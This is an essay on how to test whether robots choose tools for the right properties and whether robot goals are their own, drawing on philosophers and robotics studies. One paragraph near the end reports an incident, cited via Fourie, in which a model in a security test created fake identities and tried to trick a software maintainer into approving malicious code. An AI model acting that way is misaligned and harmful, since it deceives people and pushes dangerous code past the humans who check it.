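GPT-5.2's poor scores don't show how well later models would choose, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones. General-purpose models now do much more than suggest features. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) cites recent studies in which they operated robots without training on the particular task.

Another approach is to train a *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. One such model, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, was trained on a mixture of robot experience and material from the web, and *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* reports that it can handle objects in surroundings it didn't meet in training. This generalisation is impressive, but it isn't yet evidence that the model can select tools, because a robot could generalise in this way just by finding a familiar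 spoon in an unfamiliar kitchen. To show that it selects tools, a researcher would have to offer it objects that nobody had used for the task in its training data, as Akbulut and colleagues did with the canes and the crowbars.

The word "tool" can also mislead, because it sometimes means software rather than a physical object. *Evolve Vision-Language-Action Model into an Agent with On-the-fly Tool-use* (2026) describes a robot system whose tools are software modules, for example for processing images. The system's success rate was 20% higher than that of standard systems on tasks such as picking up and placing things in the dark, but this doesn't show that it can choose a physical tool such as a rake.

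### The tests applied

The table applies four of the tests to robots that make different amounts of the choice themselves. "Not tested" means the researchers ran no such trial. For Olivia, "not reported" means the information is missing from the accounts by A\*STAR Research and Gowrishankar.

| Robot | Does the choice change with the task? | Does it follow the relevant property? | Does the robot replace an object that fails? | Does it stop when the result loses its value? |
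|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted welding robot | No, the script fixes the tool and the path | No, a person chose the torch | No | No, unless the script includes a check for this |
| Stoytchev's robot | The movement does; choice of tool not tested | It follows colour first, then what the tool does | It drops movements that fail; it had no second tool | Not tested |
| Olivia | Yes, in that different limb templates suit different tasks | It follows shape but not weight; stiffness not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
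| Akbulut and colleagues' robots | The relevant features do; the same objects in two tasks not tested | Yes for shape and weight; no for friction | Yes, between attempts | Not tested |

The entries for the welding robot follow from how a script works and don't require an experiment. If the script doesn't check for the door, the robot will weld even when the door is missing.

Akbulut and colleagues' robots do best overall, but two of their entries should be read with caution. The relevant features changed from task to task, but so did the available objects. A stricter trial would give the arm the same seven objects with the puck at two distances, so that an object too short for one distance would be long enough for the other. The method also includes trying the next candidate when an object fails, but a tester should check that the program does this without a researcher's help.

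None of the entries in the last column comes from an experiment. Engineers want to know how often a robot succeeds, so a trial in which the right response is to do nothing seems like a waste of time. But a simple trial of this kind would take only a few minutes. Akbulut and colleagues count the pulling task as done when the puck is within the arm's reach. A tester could start the program with the puck out of reach, let it choose a cane, and then push the puck within reach by hand before the arm picks up the cane. If the arm still fetches the cane and pulls, its choice of cane depended on the task, but its use of the cane did not depend on whether the task was already done.

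### When the planner and the controller come apart

Many robots divide the work between a *planner*, which selects actions, and a *controller*, which moves the joints. If the planner is a language model, it can generate a reason for its choice, such as "take the long rod, because it is stiff". The reason may be correct without affecting what the gripper does. If the controller selects by color, like the arm with the red rods, the gripper's movements will still match the planner's output as long as the stiff rod is the red one.

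Akbulut and colleagues' four-legged robot clearly separates choosing a platform from using it. The program selects a platform for properties such as its height and the area of its top. It then runs a skill in which the robot walks forward a set distance and reaches up with its arm. The manufacturer's walking controller, which the researchers couldn't access, detects an obstacle on the way and steps onto it. The researchers couldn't simulate the step, so their simulated robot started on the platform. The walking controller would presumably step onto an unsuitable crate in the same way, if it could.

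This is not necessarily a defect, because a robot as a whole can select an object for a property if the planner's choice depends on that property and the controller reliably takes the chosen object. Similarly, a person can pick a spade for its sharp edge even though her leg muscles have no information about why she picked it. But the controller must sometimes use the property too. For example, a selfie stick is no use as a long tool if the arm grips it in the middle. Akbulut and colleagues found that their method put the grip and contact points in the wrong places on an iron crowbar, though this did no harm because the program had already rejected the crowbar as too heavy.

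The tester can expose a mismatch by intercepting what the planner sends to the controller. She puts out two rods of the same length, one stiff and one floppy, and lets the planner choose. She then makes one change at a time:

- She changes the message so that it names the floppy rod. If the gripper still goes to the stiff one, something other than the message is steering it.
- She leaves the name alone but changes the stated reason from "stiff" to "floppy". A controller that uses this information should pull more gently, or change its grip. If nothing changes, the stated reason had no effect after the choice.
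- She leaves the message alone and swaps the two rods after the planner has finished. If the arm picks up the floppy rod and sweeps with it to the end, the controller doesn't check for stiffness. If the arm then puts it down and the planner chooses again, the system as a whole does correct the mistake.

A researcher also needs to test the planner's choice, because a language model can give a good reason for a choice it made on other grounds. She can change which rod is stiff and see whether the planner's choice changes too. If the planner picks the rod on the left and calls it stiff wherever the stiff rod is, the stated reason didn't guide the choice. Some recent systems make such tests easier. The software in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* keeps the robot's functions separate from the model that calls them, so a researcher can replace the planner and leave the rest unchanged.

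GPT-5.2 suggested nearly all the relevant features when the program asked for features, but chose badly when Akbulut and colleagues asked it for an object. It may have named the right properties without using them. Or it may have overlooked weight in both tasks, since it at first left mass off its list of features, and heavy crowbars were among the objects that the picture-based methods wrongly favoured. In that case, its choices were consistent with its reasons, and both were wrong. Asking it for the features and the object in the same trial, and then giving it the weights, would help to separate the two explanations.

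### When a policy succeeds through a correlation

A vision-language-action model may have no separate planner whose messages a tester could intercept. It learns a *policy*, a rule that maps camera images to arm movements, and this rule can depend on anything that correlated with success in the training data. If the demonstrators kept stiff rods on the left of the rack, the policy may have learned just to reach left.

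The red rods showed how to separate one such cue from stiffness. In real training data there are usually several candidates, and the tester can cross them all at once. Suppose that the stiff rods in training were red, thick, on the left and close to the gripper. She lays out one stiff and one floppy rod of the same length, which always differ in all four respects, and lets the stiff rod be red or blue, thick or thin, left or right, and near or far in every combination. That makes

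$$2^4 = 16$$

scenes, and only one of them matches the training data. She should first press each rod against the bench in view of the camera, so that the policy can see which one bends.

A policy that follows stiffness takes the stiff rod in all 16 scenes. A policy that follows colour takes it in the eight scenes where it is red, and takes the floppy one in the other eight. The colour-following policy's success rate falls from 100% in the familiar scene to 50% overall. Its failures all occur when the stiff rod is blue, which shows that it was relying on colour. A policy that combines several cues will produce a less clear pattern, and the tester will need to repeat the scenes to identify it.

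Several recent benchmarks, including *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), evaluate how well vision-language-action models generalise and how robust they are. These tests are useful, but if every stiff rod in a test is also red, a policy could cope with new lighting, backgrounds and camera angles while still choosing rods by colour rather than stiffness.

The tester can only cross the cues she has thought of. If she has the training data, she can look for others by checking what the successful demonstrations have in common. She can also recolour the rods in the recordings at random, train a second policy on them, and compare the two policies on the same scenes. If only the first policy fails when the stiff rod is blue, its failures came from the link between colour and stiffness in the original data. This is much harder for a model that learned from a large part of the web. Nobody can list all the correlations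 in such data, and some hold almost everywhere. For example, most long, thin, straight things in people's homes are stiff.

A tester could also use Akbulut and colleagues' way of editing objects to generate hundreds of rods in simulation, changing one property at a time, and record which ones the policy takes. She should then repeat the most informative trials with real rods, because a simulator can misrepresent the property being tested, as it did with the softness of the toy shoe.

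## Deciding whose goal it is

Suppose a technician types an instruction to bring the block within reach, and the planning arm passes every test. One could still object that the technician wanted the block and the arm was only her instrument, just as the rod was the arm's. More bench trials won't resolve this objection, because they show what result the arm's behaviour is directed at, not where the goal came from.

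### The designer objection

Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, discusses sceptics who hold that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even if its behaviour sometimes surprises her. Applied to the arm, their argument has four steps:

1. The arm has its goal only because a designer or user gave it that goal.
2. If a system's goal came from outside the system, the goal isn't the system's own.
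3. A system acts of its own accord only if it pursues a goal of its own.
4. So the arm doesn't act of its own accord, and what it does is an extension of other people's agency.

Berkich points out that such a sceptic has to name something that every original agent must have but no machine can. In 1981 Lynne Rudder Baker proposed a first-person perspective. She argued that an agent must be able to form intentions, and that forming an intention means thinking "I shall do this" and endorsing that thought. No description can replace the "I" in it. Oedipus, for example, can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. In Baker's view, machines only transform information according to rules, and no amount of outside information about oneself adds up to the thought "that's me".

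Berkich accepts that nobody knows how to program such a perspective, but he denies that intentions need one. If a caveman had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the sabre-toothed tiger" before he started climbing, he would probably be eaten. An account closer to Davidson's requires only a belief that the action will bring about the result. The belief has to represent the believer, but the believer doesn't have to be self-conscious. Baker later allowed that a dog has a rudimentary first-person perspective. It wants its bone and digs where the bone is buried, without a concept of itself.

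He also thinks Baker's argument relies on too narrow a picture of programming. He describes a wind-up toy car that steers by a notched disk, with a different disk for each route. If every program worked like a disk, a machine could do only what somebody had already specified. But a robot can sense obstacles that nobody told it about and learn by trial and error. Engineers can also evolve a program by mutating it and discarding the failures, and some programs write other programs. The replaying arm is much like the toy car, but the planning arm isn't, because its route depends on where it finds the block.

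This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that designers settle everything a robot does, but it doesn't yet answer the four-step argument, which is about the purpose of the robot's actions. In Berkich's example, the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity mapped the ground and chose their own routes, but mission control told them where to go. A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that the goal was mission control's. To answer her, we have to examine the premise that a goal from outside isn't the system's own.

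### Evolution and upbringing

A crow wants grubs because evolution gave it that appetite, not because it chose to. A person's hunger has the same origin, and many of her other wants come from her parents, teachers and friends. If an outside origin were enough to disqualify a goal, hardly anyone would have goals of their own, and robots would not be a special case.

The sceptic can answer that the technician has the arm's goal, whereas evolution isn't an agent, so nobody else has the crow's goal of getting the grub. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the arm lacks the goal, because two parties can have the same one. When a customer orders soup, getting it to her table becomes the waiter's goal as well as hers, even though he has it only because she ordered it.

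Upbringing is a closer parallel than evolution because parents do have intentions. Suppose a couple want their daughter to play the violin and encourage her until she wants to as well. If she still plays at thirty, we would normally say the wish is her own. We would be less sure if her parents had punished her for showing other interests and she had never been able to consider giving up. The wish came from her parents in both cases, so its origin can't explain the difference. It seems to matter more whether she can weigh the wish against other things she wants, and drop it.

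The parallel therefore refutes the premise as it stands but suggests a better one, that a goal is a system's own only if the system can reconsider it. The planning arm can't reconsider its goal, because it has no other goals to weigh against it. If the technician replaces its description of the block with one of the sponge, it will fetch the sponge. The waiter does have other goals, such as earning his wages, and he could walk out.

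But a crow can't reconsider its hunger either. It may put off eating when it sees a hawk, but it presumably can't decide to stop wanting food. If we still think the hunger is the crow's own, something else must make it so. Philosophers have proposed two main candidates, learning and self-maintenance.

### Learning and control

Dretske, who explained how learning can give an inner state a function, also held that behaviour is a system's own when learning has given its inner states their control over it. As Butlin presents the theory, an output is an action only if three conditions hold:

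- An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of the environment.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

For example, a bird's visual system goes into a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at a few, finds that they taste good, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. A manufacturer connected the thermostat's state to its output, and evolution did the same for the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dretske therefore counts the bird's pecking as action, but not what the thermostat and the plant do.

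Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the connection has to come from learning, since evolution or a designer could set up the same one. Butlin admits that the learning requirement needs more defence than he gives it. He notes that without it plants and thermostats would count as agents, and that a system that learns depends less on what its designers knew.

Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that an agent needs control over what it does, and that it has control only if the mechanism behind its behaviour belongs to it. In his view, a system comes to own its mechanism by acting on the world and finding out what works. In one of his examples, a program has to block an attacker that shows an arrow before each move. The program can't interpret the arrows at first, but it learns from its successes which way to go. As it learns, control passes from the designers to the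 program.

The learning requirement has an odd result in the rod case. The planning arm's choice of rod isn't an action by Dretske's standard, because engineers wrote the connection between its estimate of stiffness and that choice. The arm that learned to take red rods does better by that standard, even when it picks up a floppy one. A system's choices can therefore be its own even when they are bad, just as people's mistakes are their own.

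Learning also doesn't settle where the goal came from. Someone decided that the arm would earn points for raking in blocks, whereas evolution had already made the pellets taste good to the bird.

### Reward and imitation

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too permissive. The image classifier AlexNet learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by comparing its answer for each picture with the correct label. It developed internal states that correlate with pandas, and learned to answer "panda" in those states because of the correlation. It therefore meets all three conditions, although it doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal.

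He adds that the learning must be sensitive to an output's later benefits, or its *instrumental value*. A common method of reinforcement learning, Q-learning, shows how this works. The program keeps an estimate, *Q*, of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After an action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error:

$$\text{error} = R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

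Here *R* is the reward just received, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the old estimate for the action just taken, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. The factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose an arm earns one point when the block comes within reach and nothing for picking up the rod. All the estimates start at 0, *γ* is 0.9, and the program corrects half of each error. On the first attempt, picking up the rod produces no error. Pulling produces an error of 1, so the estimate for pulling rises to 0.5. On the second attempt, picking up the rod leads to a situation with an estimated value of 0.5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The estimate for picking up the rod rises to 0.225, although that step itself earns no points.

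Suppose engineers record everything this arm does after training, and use supervised learning to train a second arm to make the same movements in response to the same camera images. The two arms might behave identically, but Butlin would count only the first as an agent. The second arm learned by having its movements compared with the recorded ones, regardless of what those movements led to. Instrumental value explains why the movements are in the recordings, but it played no part in how the second arm learned.

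Many readers will find it hard to accept that two arms could get the same results in every behavioural test and yet only one be an agent. Butlin replies that agency depends on a system's history, because we need to know why it produces an output, not just which one. This reply is weak if we only want to predict what the arm will do with a new rod, but stronger if we want to know whose goal shaped the behaviour, because how the arm came to behave that way is then an obvious place to look.

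Engineers often train a robot first on human demonstrations and then by reward. Butlin holds that a system trained by reinforcement becomes an agent gradually, as that learning comes to explain more of its outputs, and that it remains an agent if engineers later freeze its program. We would therefore expect some of the robot's movements to become actions before others. Suppose the demonstrators always took the nearest rod, and reward training then taught the arm to take the long one but did not change how it pulls. The choice of rod is clearly due to the reward. It is less clear whether the pull is too. It began as a copy, but reward training could have changed it and may have kept it because it worked. An engineer can compare the program before and after reward training to see which movements changed.

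Reward isn't always enough to make a goal the robot's own. If engineers score each grasp separately and reset the bench afterwards, no grasp affects what comes next, so the arm can't learn to do one thing for the sake of another. Butlin also excludes systems that plan with a model their programmers supplied, which rules out the planning arm as built. If the arm learned for itself what the rods do, it might qualify, and it might even act for reasons by the standard in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023). Stoytchev's robot is a borderline case, because it learned what its movements did to the puck but planned only one move ahead.

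Copies are a further problem for any account based on history. A company may train one program and install it on a thousand arms, most of which have never learned anything. It seems reasonable that the copies share the original's history, since the same learning explains what they all do. But then why can't the imitating arm share the history of the arm it imitates? Perhaps because a copy contains the internal states that the rewards shaped, whereas an imitator only reproduces the resulting movements.

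### Goals that keep a system going

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) define an agent by the three conditions that Longin found too broad, but they interpret these conditions more strictly than he does. They don't treat learning as the key to agency.

- *Individuality.* The system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them together.
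- *Asymmetry.* The system must be the source of its activity and not just undergo outside forces. It needn't supply most of the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements of its wings.
- *Norms.* The system must regulate its activity by some standard of success. As Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, summarises the condition, the system's own conditions of existence set this standard.

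The planning arm does fairly well on asymmetry, since it steers the rod to the block. It does worse on individuality. Before testing for a goal, the tester had to decide what counted as part of the arm, and nothing about the arm ruled out leaving out the camera. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent needs an observer to draw its boundary, we must ask who draws the observer's boundary, and so on without end. An organism avoids this problem because it produces and maintains its own boundary.

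The arm also fails the condition on norms. A crow that keeps failing to get grubs dies, whereas the arm carries on exactly as before if it doesn't get the block, and only the technician is worse off.

Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to living things, and Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* also notes that their conditions don't mention being alive. So perhaps a different robot could qualify, such as a battery-powered arm that has to rake in fresh batteries before the old ones go flat. Whether the arm keeps running would then depend on what it does, but an arm with a flat battery is still intact and will work again as soon as someone plugs it in. To be more like the crow, it would have to use what it fetched to repair and rebuild itself. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) still bases agency on self-maintaining systems of this kind.

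One objection to the self-maintenance account is that people pursue many goals that do nothing to keep them alive, and a hunger striker pursues one that may kill her. A defender can reply that she is an agent because she is a self-maintaining organism, whatever goals she pursues. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the strike is her own goal. Self-maintenance may explain what makes something an agent better than it explains which goals belong to it.

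### The case against current AI

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) concludes that current AI lacks genuine agency. It distinguishes *basic agency*, which even a bacterium has when it swims towards food, from the *autonomous agency* of some mature humans.

Some who deny that AI systems have basic agency give three main reasons. First, the systems optimise outcomes that people specified in advance, so their goals are only apparent. Second, large language models don't learn from what happens after their training. Third, AI systems lack a body that is in constant exchange with its surroundings.

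Autonomous agency also requires an agent to set its own goals, have an adequate range of options, and be able to reflect on its values. The philosopher Joseph Raz illustrated the need for options with the example of a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink his drop of water now or later. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because the systems' "values" were imposed by others and the systems have no way to question them.

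The objections about bodies and learning are weaker against robots than against language models. The planning arm has a body and uses camera feedback to adjust to the bench as it moves. Some robots also keep learning while they work. The objection about pre-set outcomes applies to the arm, but it seems to apply to the bacterium too. Evolution fixed what the bacterium seeks, and the bacterium can't adopt a different aim.

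Formosa and colleagues could answer that survival is the bacterium's own goal because the bacterium is what will die. This is probably the best answer, but it relies on self-maintenance and no longer on programmers having set the arm's objective. The arm clearly lacks autonomous agency, but so does a bear that steals food from campers, and Formosa and colleagues count the bear as an agent.

None of these philosophers discusses the arms in the rod case, but applying their accounts gives roughly these verdicts:

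| System | Dretske | Butlin | Barandiaran and colleagues | Formosa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning arm | Not an agent, because it didn't learn | Not an agent, because it didn't learn | Not an agent, because it doesn't maintain itself | Not an agent, because people set its objective |
| Arm trained only by imitation | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Arm trained by reward | Agent | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
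| Crow | Agent, in what it has learned to do | Probably an agent | Agent | Agent, at least in the basic sense |

### The end and the means

A system's choice of means can be its own even if somebody else supplied the end. The technician asked for the block, but she didn't ask for the long rod, and she may not have looked at what was on the bench. For a few seconds the arm also had the goal of gripping the rod, which it had worked out from her instruction and what its camera showed.

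Engineers wrote the method by which the planning arm chooses, but that doesn't make the choice theirs. The result also depended on a bench they had never seen. Similarly, a teacher who shows a pupil how to do long division hasn't done the pupil's later sums. With the replaying arm, however, a person chose the rod when making the recording, and with the table arm, the choice was largely its builder's.

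To tell these cases apart, the tester can lay out objects that nobody prepared for, such as a walking stick and a rolled-up newspaper, and ask the engineers which one the arm will take. If they can find out only by running the program or repeating its calculation, they hadn't already made the choice. The arm also has to keep choosing objects that work, since the engineers couldn't predict an arm that chose at random either.

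How much the arm chooses for itself depends on the instruction. If the technician says "use the long rod", the arm chooses only the movement. If she says "keep the bench ready for the next experiment", fetching the block is a means to that goal, and the arm may have chosen it as well as the movement.

Fourie describes a case reported by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, during a security test, created several fake identities and tried to trick the maintainer of a software project into approving malicious code. The model was pursuing its programmed goal, but Fourie treats the incident as evidence that AI systems can adopt further goals that nobody programmed. Although people set the original goal, it would be misleading to say that the model's developers chose these means of pursuing it.

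So the report on the rod case should mention both the arm and the technician. "The arm took the long rod in order to bring in the block, as the technician had asked" is more accurate than "the technician fetched the block with a robot", which leaves out that the arm picked the rod.

### Who makes what a robot builds

Suppose there is no long rod, so the arm lashes two short rods together with the rope and uses them to rake in the block. Has it made a rake? According to Juvshik's *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence* (2021), something is an artefact of a certain kind only if it is the successful product of an intention to make that kind of thing. A carpenter, for example, makes a chair only if she intends to make one. On this view, if the arm has no intentions, the lashed rods are a rake only if someone else intended to make one.

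Juvshik discusses a factory that makes frozen yogurt with almost no human help. If a sophisticated AI that is a genuine agent runs the factory, the AI itself intends to make frozen yogurt, though in 2021 he thought no such AI existed yet. If ordinary programs run it, the intention belongs to the factory's designers, who intended to make frozen yogurt by building something that would make it for them.

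The rake doesn't fit either description well, because the arm's engineers wanted it to fetch blocks and may never have thought about rakes. The closest case is one that Juvshik considers in a footnote, an algorithm that teaches itself to make frozen yogurt. He suggests two ways to treat it:

- The product isn't frozen yogurt at first, but it can become so when people adopt it as frozen yogurt. He calls this *appropriation*. Someone who takes home a piece of driftwood to hold wine bottles makes a wine rack in this way, without altering the wood. Similarly, the lashed rods would become a rake when the technician decided to keep them as one.
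- The programmer is like an inventor who works by trial and error. In that case, the arm's engineers made the rake through a process whose result they couldn't foresee.

The first suggestion seems better for the rake. The lashed rods already had the role of a rake while the arm was raking with them, though they weren't yet a rake. This may sound odd, but Juvshik's condition is only about what kind of thing an object is, not the role it has.

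The word "maker" is also ambiguous. Juvshik distinguishes the person who designs an artefact, the person who assembles it, and the person who guides the assembly. In an example he borrows from Hilary Kornblith, Harry assembles carabiners, the metal clips climbers use, without knowing what they are for. They are still carabiners because their designer intended to make carabiners. When Nair's robot builds a hammer on request, the person decides that it will be a hammer, while the robot picks the parts and joins them. The robot is the assembler, and it also did some of the designing for this particular hammer.

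### Robots as artists

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art?*, Mikalonytė and Kneer (2022) studied how people without a philosophical theory judge such cases. They recruited 693 people in the United States online for two experiments and analysed the answers of the 511 who met their criteria, 254 in the first and 257 in the second.

Each participant read a short story in which either a person or an autonomous robot produces a painting. In some versions, the person or robot decides to make one. In the others, they make it by accident when they knock over some paint while cleaning the studio. The painting looks abstract in the first experiment and like a fairly realistic landscape in the second. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the painting was art and that an artist had made it. They also rated whether the person or robot had wanted to make a painting, believed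 they were making one, and made it intentionally.

The table shows how much higher the ratings were for the human than for the robot, averaged over deliberate and accidental paintings. The unit is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Statement | Abstract painting | Landscape |
|---|---|---|
| "The painting is art" | 0.33 | 0.09, not statistically significant |
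| "The painting was made by an artist" | 1.18 | 1.19 |

People were therefore about as willing to call the robot's painting art as the human's, but much less willing to call the robot an artist. They also attributed less desire, belief and intention to the robot. In the story about the deliberate abstract painting, the robot "decides to create a piece of art", yet the average ratings of its desire, belief and intention weren't significantly above the middle of the scale. Participants who saw more of these mental states in the painter were more likely to call it an artist. This correlation fits the idea that people were reluctant to call the robot an artist because they doubted it had a mind, but doesn't prove it.

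The accidental paintings are a problem for Juvshik's condition if we take it to describe how people ordinarily think about art. Participants rated them lower than the deliberate ones but still tended to agree that the accidental landscapes were art. He could reply that someone who keeps such a canvas and hangs it up has appropriated it.

Mikalonytė and Kneer used a single question for each judgement and tested no art experts. They also warn that popular intuitions shouldn't decide the philosophical or legal questions. They didn't ask whether the robot's programmers were the artists, which would have been the most useful question for assessing the designer objection. We therefore don't know whether participants thought somebody else was the artist or that there was no artist.
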